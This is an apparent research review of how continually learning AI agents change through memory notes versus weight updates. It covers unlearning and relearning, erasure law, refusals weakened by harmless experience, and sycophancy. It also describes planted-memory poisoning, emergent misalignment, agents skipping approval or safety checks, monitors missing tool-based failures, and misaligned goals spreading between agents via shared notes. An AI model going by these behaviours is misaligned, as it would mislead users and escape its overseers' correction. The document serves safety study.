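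After unlearning, a model may fail every question about the deleted material. To find out whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach, researchers briefly retrain the model and see what returns. Retraining on the deleted facts themselves reveals little, because any model would learn them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, avoid this problem by splitting the material into two parts that share as little information as possible. They make the model unlearn both parts, retrain it on one, and test it on the other. Most of the knowledge that returns must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

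They applied this to knowledge about cyberattacks, which they measured with four-option questions. The original model scored 57.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| The most resistant combination tested | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With RMU, retraining restored about nine tenths of the lost accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the same uneven spread of activations that makes repeated edits risky. Ordinary unlearning mostly shifts activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and retraining easily reverses those shifts. The method that better resists retraining concentrates on directions in which activations vary little.

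Knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. One question asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. When the researchers retrained the model on similarly worded questions about authors it was supposed to remember, such as one born in Taipei, some of the forgotten names came back. In one setting, a few updates were enough, but retraining on other questions about the forgotten authors did not bring the names back, even though many of those questions contained them.

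*BLUR* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found that harmless text could accidentally undo unlearning, and did so more effectively when it shared subject matter with the deleted material. Yoon and colleagues found that most of this difference disappeared when each set of texts got the same amount of training. They could suppress the return of the names by rewording the material in many ways before unlearning it.

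This is a problem for a company that updates its agent every night. It could make the model unlearn where client 4471 lives, then unintentionally restore her address by training the model on a hundred questions of the form "Where does client 9035 live?"

Some newer methods resist retraining better. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), models answered only 3 per cent of questions about the forgotten facts after further training on unrelated text. When the researchers retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics, its accuracy on the other three reached 5 per cent after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), one method produced a model that stayed close to one that had never seen the material, even throughout retraining. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted retraining better than older methods but did not meet that standard.

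A model may also resist relearning deleted material because unlearning damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained eleven models after unlearning. The RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material, while several others regained little because their general abilities had already collapsed. In *BLADE* (2026), both the new method and its closest rival became less effective after one pass of retraining, though that pass used the same facts the model was meant to forget.

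### Traces that can be listed, and traces that cannot

When deletion from a text store fails, the company can list the sentences that remain and have a model or a clerk check whether they reveal the address. If they do, it can delete more records and repeat the check.

A company with years of real notes can have the list and still not know which records to delete. Zhang and colleagues knew where the evidence was because they had written it, spending at least twelve hours on each story. The company could instead delete more than necessary. Removing every record that mentions client 4471 or her flatmate would probably be enough, though the company would also lose useful information.

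If an agent has learned someone's address, a copy may remain in its weights after the company deletes the notes that contain it. Weights have no separate entries for developers to list, so developers can only try to get the model to reveal the address. If one attempt fails, another might still succeed. Even a thorough test is out of date after the next weight update.

Lin and colleagues propose a way to say how good a deletion is. Whoever tests it first declares which stores and ways of access the claim covers, and which questions someone might ask. The deletion counts as verified if the probability that a random question from this range exposes the information is at most some small number ε:

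$$\Pr_{q \sim Q}\big[\,q \text{ exposes the item}\,\big] \le \varepsilon$$

This standard was written for memory stores, but a company could also apply it to a model. Suppose it sets ε at 1 per cent. If the true rate were just above that, there would be about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one of 300 random questions would expose the address. So 300 harmless answers are fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent for the range of questions sampled, but they are no evidence about questions outside it. With a text store, the company can also inspect the records.

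A failed deletion is easier to exploit when the item is stored as text, because recovering a leftover fact from the weights may take some retraining and a good idea of what to look for.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds. For example, the company may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn the consent that allowed its use. Exceptions include records that the law requires a company to keep, so the mail-order company may have to keep an old invoice that shows the address.

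The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In the store, the right therefore covers both client 4471's original message and what the agent wrote about her, such as the note that she lives close to the harbour depot. It is less clear that the right covers everything from which someone could infer her address. The chemist's house number is not in itself information about her, and client 9035 still wants parcels delivered to 5 Mill Road.

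Article 17 doesn't mention model weights or prescribe retraining. Whether weights contain personal data is a harder legal question than whether a notes file does, but if they do, the right applies to them too. The regulation also calls for companies to be able to show that they comply. Ameur and colleagues point out that a company using encrypted records can show that no key to the message or its derived memories still exists. If a model has approximately unlearned the address, the company can show only that its own attempts to recover the address have failed.

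## Does an agent with frozen weights keep behaving as tested?

Premise 6, that an agent's test results still apply as its store grows, is doubtful because the store changes what the agent reads. Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) argues that new beliefs can change an agent's goals in practice while the model stays the same. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring any more about animals than before. Similarly, an agent trained to be honest with people and to avoid harming them will apply those values very differently if it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people and stores that conclusion.

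Herd points out that nobody would bother to remember a conclusion that didn't affect what they did. Useful memories therefore change behaviour, and it is hard to keep the useful changes while blocking the ones that shift an agent's values. The line about refunds and high ratings is a true observation about customers that doesn't mention goals, but an agent trained to please customers will still treat it as advice.

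In 2025 Herd's only evidence was anecdotal. For example, some people thought a memory feature had led chatbots to claim that they were self-aware and wanted to survive. Herd suggested that researchers could test the idea on simple agents without waiting for better ones, and several groups have since done so.

### Notes that weaken refusals

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that become less safe as they learn, even though nobody attacks them. They call this misevolution. One of their agents repairs software using Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed frozen. Over three rounds of repair tasks, the agent condensed its experience into written strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context:

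| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Carried out the request | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with strategies neither refused nor succeeded. It had learned the strategies by fixing bugs, and nobody had shown it any malware.

A second experiment tested whether agents learn bad shortcuts from past ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request for which the well-rated action was wrong. In one medical case, an agent that had earned good feedback by reassuring people and suggesting deep breathing gave the same advice to a user who had been shot. The seven models acted unsafely in 71.8 per cent of cases on average when given the histories, and in none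 without them.

That figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary history would mislead an agent, because the researchers designed these histories to mislead. A longer simulation came closer to ordinary use. A customer-service agent collected its own memories over 100 rounds with simulated users, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to connect refunds with ratings, which is almost exactly the mail-order agent's habit.

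One simulation with ten test requests can't establish how common such collapses are, but it does show that test results from round 50 may no longer hold at round 60. This supports the view of Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, that testers should not treat a learning system as frozen. The simulation also shows an advantage of written memory, since the researchers could trace the collapse to a particular refund.

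### Training that weakens refusals

Shao and colleagues found a similar loss of safety in models that update their own weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. The researchers trained two models this way for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten. The share of safe responses gradually fell during training, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which learns to operate a computer by practising what it recently got wrong, stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

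Safety declined gradually in the self-trained models and suddenly in the agent with memories. If this difference held in general, regular tests would give more warning of declines caused by weight updates than of declines caused by stored memories. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from two training runs and one simulated customer-service desk.

### Which damage is easier to undo?

Removing the coding agent's strategies raises its refusal rate from 54.4 per cent back to 99.4 per cent. When Shao and colleagues tried to repair a self-trained model with further safety training, its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below where it had started. This difference may not mean that a store is much easier to repair, because the first remedy removed what the agent had learned and the second added more training.

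The figure of 99.4 per cent is the agent's score before it had any strategies. Without them, the same model receives the same input as before, so its score has to return to that level, apart from random variation. The agent also loses everything it learned about fixing software. Developers could do the same for a self-trained model by reloading the copy they saved before training, which would restore its old score just as fully.

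Safety training has the harder aim of restoring the old caution while keeping the new skills. Shao and colleagues tried an equivalent remedy for the memory store. They told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and to decide based on the current situation. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, a little over a quarter of the way back to its original level. The share of harmful requests it carried out fell from 20.6 to 13.1 per cent. In the 40 cases with misleading histories, the same instruction reduced unsafe actions from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

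The instruction seems to have worked better than the safety training, but the two experiments used different tests and very different models. The coding agent ran on a model with 480 billion weights that its developers had already trained as an assistant. The self-trained model had 7 billion weights and started from a base model, which has not had that training. To compare the two ways of learning fairly, researchers would have to give one model the same experience twice, once as notes and once as training data, and then try to repair both versions.

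The comparison does support premise 4, that people can detach a store and get back the agent they tested. It can't show that they can remove the harmful lessons and keep the good ones.

### Lessons from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why harmless experience makes an agent less safe. They had agents practise ordinary tasks on websites and in a simulated household, and store short lessons. Before each new step, an agent retrieved the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then tested the web agents with harmful requests from BrowserART and part of Agent-SafetyBench, and the household agents with harmful requests from SafeAgentBench.

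When given lessons from a fixed set of harmless tasks, all seven models carried out a larger share of harmful requests on all three benchmarks, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Similar increases appeared when the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, and the agents did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

Longer inputs can make models less reliable whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control. They removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful BrowserART requests that each agent carried out:

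| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Almost all of the change therefore came from the content of the lessons. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because lessons from completed tasks describe how to do things and hardly ever when to decline. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents even less safe.

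The researchers also read cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, a lesson had supplied a procedure that was harmless in its original setting, such as how to light something. In others, it had only helped the agent format its commands correctly. Such formatting help explained between 18 and 39 per cent of the failures on the household tests, depending on the model. Those agents had looked safe partly because they lacked the skill to do what the user asked. Any method that made them more competent, including training, might have had the same effect.

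One remedy is to store refusals as well. When Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and kept the refusals, the agents later carried out far fewer harmful requests, but they also completed fewer harmless tasks. The mail-order agent might store its refusal of a fraudulent return and then turn away an honest customer with a similar story.

Rewriting notes can also make an agent worse at its ordinary work. *Useful memories become faulty* describes tests on five benchmarks in which a model wrote lessons from its past attempts. The same attempts produced different lessons when the model rewrote its notes on a different schedule. An agent that kept selected raw records and wrote no lessons did at least as well as every agent that wrote them. A company could therefore have its agent write fewer lessons without losing performance, but the agent might still become less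 likely to refuse requests it should refuse, since raw records of completed tasks also show it carrying out requests.

### Is the learning really to blame?

An agent that fails a safety test after months of learning might have failed it on the first day too. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each learning agent with an otherwise identical one that never updates itself. Both work as personal assistants for a fictional user whose emails, calendar, health records and finances fill 89 files. The learning agent first completes a series of ordinary tasks and may revise its standing instructions, memory procedures, or tools and skills, but its weights never change. The researchers then stop the learning and give both agents the same new tasks, all of which can be completed safely.

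The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the unchanged agents failed none. However, the researchers had searched for tests with exactly this contrast. Their software rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the learning agent failed and the unchanged agent passed. The total of zero therefore reflects how they chose the tests, and a better estimate comes from all the versions that the software tried:

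| Tests counted | Learning agent failed | Unchanged agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Final tests chosen by the search | 316 of 720 (43.9%) | 0 of 720 |
| All versions tried | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) |

In the second row, learning adds about 8 percentage points to an already high failure rate. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, since there were 514 cases where only the learning agent failed and 242 where only the unchanged agent did. This difference may overstate the effect in everyday use, because the search targeted such cases.

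The learning agents also completed more of the final tasks, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent. Many of their failures came from applying a rule that had been useful in one situation to another where it was wrong. For example, an assistant that had learned to combine a person's records for a medical appointment might combine them again when an employer asked a question.

Changes to tools and skills led to failures in 55.8 per cent of the final tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for standing instructions and 37.1 per cent for memory procedures. In one case, the agent built a tool that removed sensitive details only when someone asked for it. Mistakes in tools may also be easy to overlook. The researchers built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning. With one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten failures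 from instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent of those from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code.

SEABench attributes each failure to the learning process as a whole. To attribute a failure to a single note, the researchers would have to delete only that note and rerun the agent.

### Memories that make an agent too agreeable

An agent can also get worse at telling people things they don't want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested it with 200 questions that needed an objective answer, after storing information about the user's own beliefs. Without memory, six models gave sycophantic answers 19.3 per cent of the time on average. With four different memory systems, the researchers put the average at between 37.5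 and 44.9 per cent. (Their results for the individual models give a slightly higher range, 39.8 to 45.1 per cent.)

The model mattered more than the memory system. The rate rose from 2.5 per cent to at most 8.5 for GPT-5.1, and from 30.5 per cent to as much as 90 for Qwen-3-8B. Every question came with a belief that could mislead the agent, so a company should expect lower rates in ordinary conversations.

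Remembering a user's personality traits also affected agents' actions. An agent that remembers its user is impatient may skip an approval step or turn off a safety check when it runs a program. In tests of such choices, the models' average failure rate rose from 38.6 per cent without memory to between 61 and 76 per cent with it. The paper's introduction gives the rate without memory as 5.1 per cent, but its table of results contradicts that.

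An agent may make the problem worse when it writes its notes. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes an experiment in which agents sometimes recorded a user's claim with more confidence than the user had expressed. When researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. For example, if a customer writes "I think the kettle may be faulty", the mail-order agent might record that the kettle is faulty.

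### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change behaviour far outside the subject it covers. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure program code, the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from weakened refusals because the model gives harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful.

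Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how widely this happens. They trained adapters for eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice. They then tested each model for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out any question on the subject of the training. For each kind of misbehaviour, they calculated

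$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where *r* is the share of answers that show it. A model that deceives in 20 per cent of answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards has a shift of 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 1 means that the model now misbehaves in every answer. The averages varied enormously:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
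| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. The two newest models changed least, but the result for Qwen3.8-27B may depend on its unusual design, which prevented the adapter from modifying much of the model. The result for Ministral may partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 points. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset.

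When the researchers trained the same models on the same questions with good answers, the shift was close to zero, so the bad answers caused the problem rather than training itself. This is consistent with what Shao and colleagues found, because harmless training can weaken a model's refusals without making it volunteer harm. If the mail-order company trained its agent on highly rated conversations, and some of those ratings went to staff who had misled customers about warranties, it would have reason to worry about both weaker refusals and volunteered harm.

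Other researchers find the effect less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment is broad but varies from question to question, and that a model's activations before training partly predict where it will appear. Some researchers think the training strengthens a bad character that the model can already imitate, while others attribute the misalignment to the intent that the examples imply or to the training process itself.

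Studies also disagree about how easily the effect can be reversed. Earlier ones reported that a little training on good examples quickly reverses it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced both the misalignment and the apparent recovery, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for differences in response length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that some other remedies reduce the misbehaviour but leave a part of it that only certain prompts bring out. A model treated this way could pass the company's tests and still misbehave when a customer's message contained such a prompt. Developers who trained an adapter can detach it instead of relying on these remedies.

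### Planted memories

People may also try to make the agent misbehave. An agent that learns from conversations also learns from dishonest ones, and what it learns stays in its store after the conversation ends. Zhang and colleagues, who measured sycophancy, also tested whether planted memories could make harmful requests seem legitimate. The six models they tested complied with about 3 per cent of harmful requests on average without memory, and about 20 per cent with planted memories.

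Published success rates for such attacks vary widely, and Lin and colleagues warn against comparing them because studies count success differently. One attack on a memory system worked in 76.6 per cent of the cases in which the agent retrieved the planted record, but in only 35.6 per cent of all attempts, because the agent retrieved the record less than half of the time. Another attack succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time although fewer than one record in a thousand was planted. A company that checked a random sample of 500 records would therefore have a good chance of finding no planted ones.

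Checking memories when the agent uses them can help. Zhang and colleagues built a small filter between the memory search and the model that prioritises memories suited to the current task, without changing the weights or the stored notes. For GPT-4o-mini in one personal-assistant system, the filter reduced compliance with harmful requests from 16.8 to 4.4 per cent. The agent's score on a test of useful memory rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8.

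If the company kept no memory store and trained its agent on customer conversations instead, the risk would remain, because the same dishonest customers would contribute to the training data. Their conversations would have no effect until the next update, and developers could screen them first. But a bad conversation that got through would affect every copy of the agent, and developers could not undo the effect by deleting a single record.

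### Can values spread from one agent to another?

Companies often run many copies of an agent at once, and the copies may share a memory store. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), an essay by Alex Mallen for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a shared store could make a rare attitude common. Suppose that one session in a thousand leads an agent to conclude that it should resist some company policy. Most conclusions have no tendency to spread, but an agent that cares about the long term has a reason to influence later sessions, so it is more likely to write its conclusion down for them. A company running 5,000 sessions a day could expect about five such notes daily, and any copy may read them. Tests before release could easily miss an attitude this rare.

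Mallen called the risk speculative in 2025. Since then, Das and colleagues have shown that one step of the process is possible, because a harmful goal can pass from one agent to another through a memory store. They used prompts to give one agent either a harmful goal or a set of values that might lead to one, then let an ordinary agent work with the first agent's notes. The second agent acted on the harmful goal in 58 per cent of runs when the prompt had stated the goal, and in 18 per cent when it had given only values. It never did so when the first agent had an ordinary prompt. The experiments don't measure how often an agent would develop a harmful goal by itself.

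One argument in the discussion of Mallen's essay is that the attitudes most likely to spread in the near future are those developers already see during training, such as careless work and cheating on measures of success, rather than a desire for power. The refund habit is of this kind. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* still describes spread after release as the most plausible way for current AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers, but calls it quite unlikely for now.

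Text can spread a harmful goal between different models more easily than an adapter can, because any model can read a text file, while an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. Das and colleagues found that goals passed between different models through notes, in some cases from a weaker model to a stronger one. A company that replaces a misbehaving model but keeps its notes may therefore pass the problem to the new one. Agents can also pass on goals through other files. When Das and colleagues removed the memory feature but let ordinary files persist, the second agent still acted on the harmful goal in 11 per cent of runs.

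A weight update spreads a change faster, since every copy of the agent receives it at once, but the agent has less control over what it passes on. Mallen notes that when developers train a model on human feedback, they decide which behaviour to reinforce, and the model has no simple way to send a particular message to its successors. An agent with a notes file can write that message directly into the file.

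Mallen's suggested precautions mostly limit how far a note can spread. A company can divide its store among separate groups of agents, run some agents without memory, and delete old memories regularly. It can also keep the store in readable text, although Mallen warns that agents might hide messages in it. Since the original model behaved well, the company can have a copy with no access to the store monitor the other agents. That copy can't pick up a bad attitude from the notes, but it may fail to recognise a bad action because it lacks the information in the store. If it saw the mail-order agent send a parcel to 18 Harbour Lane, it couldn't tell that client 4471 had moved.

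## What can an agent not learn from a store alone?

A company choosing between notes and weight updates will care about its agent's performance as well as its safety. If agents that learn only from notes perform much worse, developers will train the weights, even if what the weights contain is hard to read, correct or delete. The safety case for a separate store therefore depends partly on how much an agent can learn from one.

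That varies with what the agent has to learn:

- A fact, such as client 4471's address.
- A procedure, such as the steps for processing the return of a faulty kettle.
- A skill, such as working out what an angry customer wants, even in situations that no note describes.
- A new concept, meaning an idea that was absent from the model's training data and that other new ideas build on. The mail-order company probably needs none of these, but a research laboratory might.

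### Facts

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *If an LLM Were a Character, Would It Know Its Own Story?*, tested how well a model keeps track of a long story. They took Llama 3.1 8B through *Hamlet*, with the characters renamed so that the model could rely less on having read the play, and asked 196 questions along the way. Two versions of the model received the earlier scenes as text, either in full or as summaries. For the other two, the researchers put the scenes into the model by training an adapter or by model editing. The table gives the scores out of 100:

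| Method | Who a character is | What happened | How relationships changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 74.2 | 58.8 | 43.7 | 58.0 |
| Summaries | 73.5 | 54.2 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| Adapter | 69.1 | 53.6 | 22.7 | 25.6 |
| Model editing | 67.3 | 43.7 | 19.2 | 21.9 |

Text did better in every column, but the overall scores for the adapter and for model editing are hard to reconcile with their other scores and probably exaggerate the gap. The adapter did almost as well as the summaries on questions about what had happened, but far worse on questions about relationships, where the model has to work out how a later scene changes what an earlier one established. A company has the same problem when a client moves house and earlier records go out of date.

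The test suited text because the earlier scenes fitted into the model's context. A year of customer messages would not fit, so the agent would have to search for the relevant ones.

Better training can also narrow the gap. *RPMem* (2026) trains a weight-based memory to carry information about a user between sessions. On two benchmarks about users' histories, it beat every realistic alternative tested and beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 25 percentage points. Some of the weakness Fan and colleagues found in 2025 may therefore come from their training methods.

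*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) illustrates a different weakness of a store with a simple case. If an answer depends on 50 separate records and the software retrieves only 20, the agent can't be sure of getting it right. A larger context window, a good summary or repeated searches can solve this. If the company only wants to count the complaints about kettles, a database query can do it without the model reading any.

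The evidence therefore favours a store for facts, especially facts that change. A company that keeps its clients' addresses in a table can correct and delete them with little or no loss in performance.

### Procedures

A frozen model can do things it has never managed before if someone tells it how. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents 97 tasks, four times each. Without memory, an agent based on Mistral Large failed 84 of them all four times. It solved 22 of those 84 with written instructions in memory, but only 5 with stored experience. Some of these gains may be luck, since an agent that fails four times might succeed on the fifth, but luck should have helped both kinds of memory about equally.

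*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared text updates with weight updates directly. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B worked through a series of tasks in each of four settings: bugs in one software library, file management through a set of apps, measurements in a simulated laboratory, and faulty queries for one financial database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task before learning from it, and only those attempts counted, so the scores measure what it had learned from earlier tasks.

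In one version, the software kept successful past attempts as text and put them in front of the model until the space ran out. In another, reinforcement learning changed an adapter after each round of attempts. A third version did both. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

| Setting | No learning | Weight updates | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
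| Files and apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Text raised the average by 20.6 points, and weight updates raised it by 8.2. The further gain from using both is small enough to be chance. But adding reinforcement learning raised the average under all four rules tested for choosing which attempts to keep, by as much as 6.3 points. A different training method, in which the model imitates a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or feedback, left the average slightly lower than no learning.

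The database tasks were the only ones where weight updates did about as well as text. That series had 44 tasks, about twice as many as the other series, so training may catch up as experience accumulates. But the database tasks also differ from the rest in other ways, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

The agent with text memory saved time by looking up less. In the app tasks, it almost stopped consulting the documentation, because its past attempts showed how the apps worked. But it also skipped checks it still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. On the last task of one series, it skipped the query in all 16 attempts, whereas the agent with no memory ran one every time.

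Adding reinforcement learning restored many of these checks without the unnecessary lookups. In one task, the agent had to ask its user's roommates for their shares of an electricity bill. With text alone, it sent the requests and declared the task finished, but with reinforcement learning added, it read the requests back before declaring the task finished. A mail-order agent with good notes on past returns might similarly approve a return without opening the order. The agent that learned only from text was less careful in this respect, so an agent with a readable store doesn't always act more safely.

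### How long can notes replace training?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, the essay that proposes training models to write better notes, argues that notes and documentation can replace weight updates for most practical work. One reason is that a day's work, or even a month's, is very little data to train a model on. The essay also works out how long the space for notes would last. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task in hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the notes fill the other half in

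$$\frac{500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

If the agent kept only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, 500,000 tokens of space would last 500 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. Longer documents can stay on disk until the agent needs them.

The essay distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent. An agent can get information from its notes, but it won't become more intelligent until it runs on the next model. The mail-order company could probably accept this limit, because a new model would arrive every few months and its agent's notes would carry over.

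However, more notes do not always help. Repeated rewriting can spoil them, and in one experiment Ding and colleagues describe, the agent ended up performing worse than it had with no memory. In another, an agent that just kept its recent history in context beat several systems designed for memory. Mirtaheri and colleagues used a plain record of past attempts, so their results don't show how well an agent would do with lessons it had written itself.

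### Rules that the agent has to infer

An agent has to work out some procedures from examples because it never receives them as instructions. Xu and colleagues argue that weight updates have an advantage here. In their account, a stored lesson helps only when the agent looks it up, and the agent mostly generalises by finding stored cases that resemble the current one. Training can instead teach a rule that applies to cases unlike any the agent has seen.

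They prove a version of this under stated conditions. Suppose a field has *k* basic items, such as drugs, and the agent has to know what happens when any two are combined. There are *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 possible pairs. A store holds the answers for *n* of them, and the agent always gets those right. The key assumption is that, on the remaining pairs, the frozen model's accuracy never exceeds some limit *ᾱ*, whichever examples it retrieves. Its overall accuracy is then at most

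$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

To reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ, the store therefore needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}}\,N$$

examples. For a target of 90 per cent, this gives:

| Accuracy limit on pairs not in the store | Examples needed with 100 items | Examples needed with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,960 | 399,600 |
| 80% | 2,475 | 249,750 |
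| 90% | No minimum | No minimum |

With ten times as many items, the store needs about a hundred times as many examples. A suitable learner that trains on the examples needs a number of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta) + \log(1/\beta)}{\delta}$$

where *d* measures how complicated the possible rules are and β is the acceptable chance of failure. The number of items does not appear, so if the rule stays equally simple, adding items costs the learner nothing.

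Xu and colleagues give an arithmetic example in which a rule combines two numbers, *a* and *b*, by multiplying them, adding a secret number *c*, and taking the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*. If *c* is 7 and *p* is 101, combining 12 and 15 gives 180 + 7 = 187, which leaves a remainder of 86. Anyone who knows the form of the rule and the value of *p* can work out *c* from this one example and then combine any two numbers.

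But an agent with frozen weights could do the same. It could work out the 7, write "multiply, add 7, take the remainder after dividing by 101" in its notes, and run those steps on a computer. Xu and colleagues accept that a written rule or program can generalise well, and that their theorem no longer applies once the frozen model reaches the target accuracy. For training, they assume a learner that already knows which family of rules to consider. They don't show that training a language model on one example would find the 7, and they report no experiment comparing notes with training on a leading model with equal computing power.

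The theorem therefore supports the narrower conclusion that storing more examples is a poor substitute for finding the rule. An agent that can find the rule and put it into words can keep it in a file, as the mail-order agent did when it wrote the line about refunds and high ratings. If an agent can't find or express the rule, training may be the only way to make it act on it.

### Skills

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates what an agent remembers about familiar problems from how good it has become at solving new ones. The test is built from ARC, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid into another, and the solver has to infer it from a few demonstrations.

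The agent worked through 200 grids from 25 puzzles, which disappeared for a while and then returned with new grids. It paid for each demonstration and each wrong answer. The researchers then stopped the learning and gave the agent 100 new grids from the same puzzles, followed by 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. They compared its costs with those of the same system with its memory wiped before every grid. For Qwen3.5-9B, the savings were:

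| What the system kept | Familiar puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Past demonstrations | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Trained weights | 57% | 29% |

For puzzles the agent had already seen, stored programs worked at least as well as training. On new puzzles, neither stored programs nor demonstrations produced measurable savings, while the model with trained weights had become better at solving them.

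The trained model learned by imitating a teacher, GLM-5.3 Flash, which had read expert guidance on how to play. To test whether the teacher could also pass on its ability in writing, Lenton and colleagues had it write notes for the smaller model. On familiar puzzles, the smaller model saved at most 6 per cent with the notes alone and 34 per cent when it also received the expert guidance. On new puzzles, notes saved little or nothing. Training therefore gave the smaller model a skill that the same teacher couldn't convey in notes.

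However, the researchers also tried reinforcement learning and a method in which the model teaches itself, and neither worked. Their result favours weight updates for skills that a better model can demonstrate. It doesn't show that an agent can learn such skills by training on its own experience, which is what most people mean by learning on the job.

This result fits the success of text in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment. All the bugs in one software library concern the same code, so a record of one repair contains facts and procedures that help with the next. A new ARC puzzle shares nothing with the old ones except the kind of reasoning it requires.

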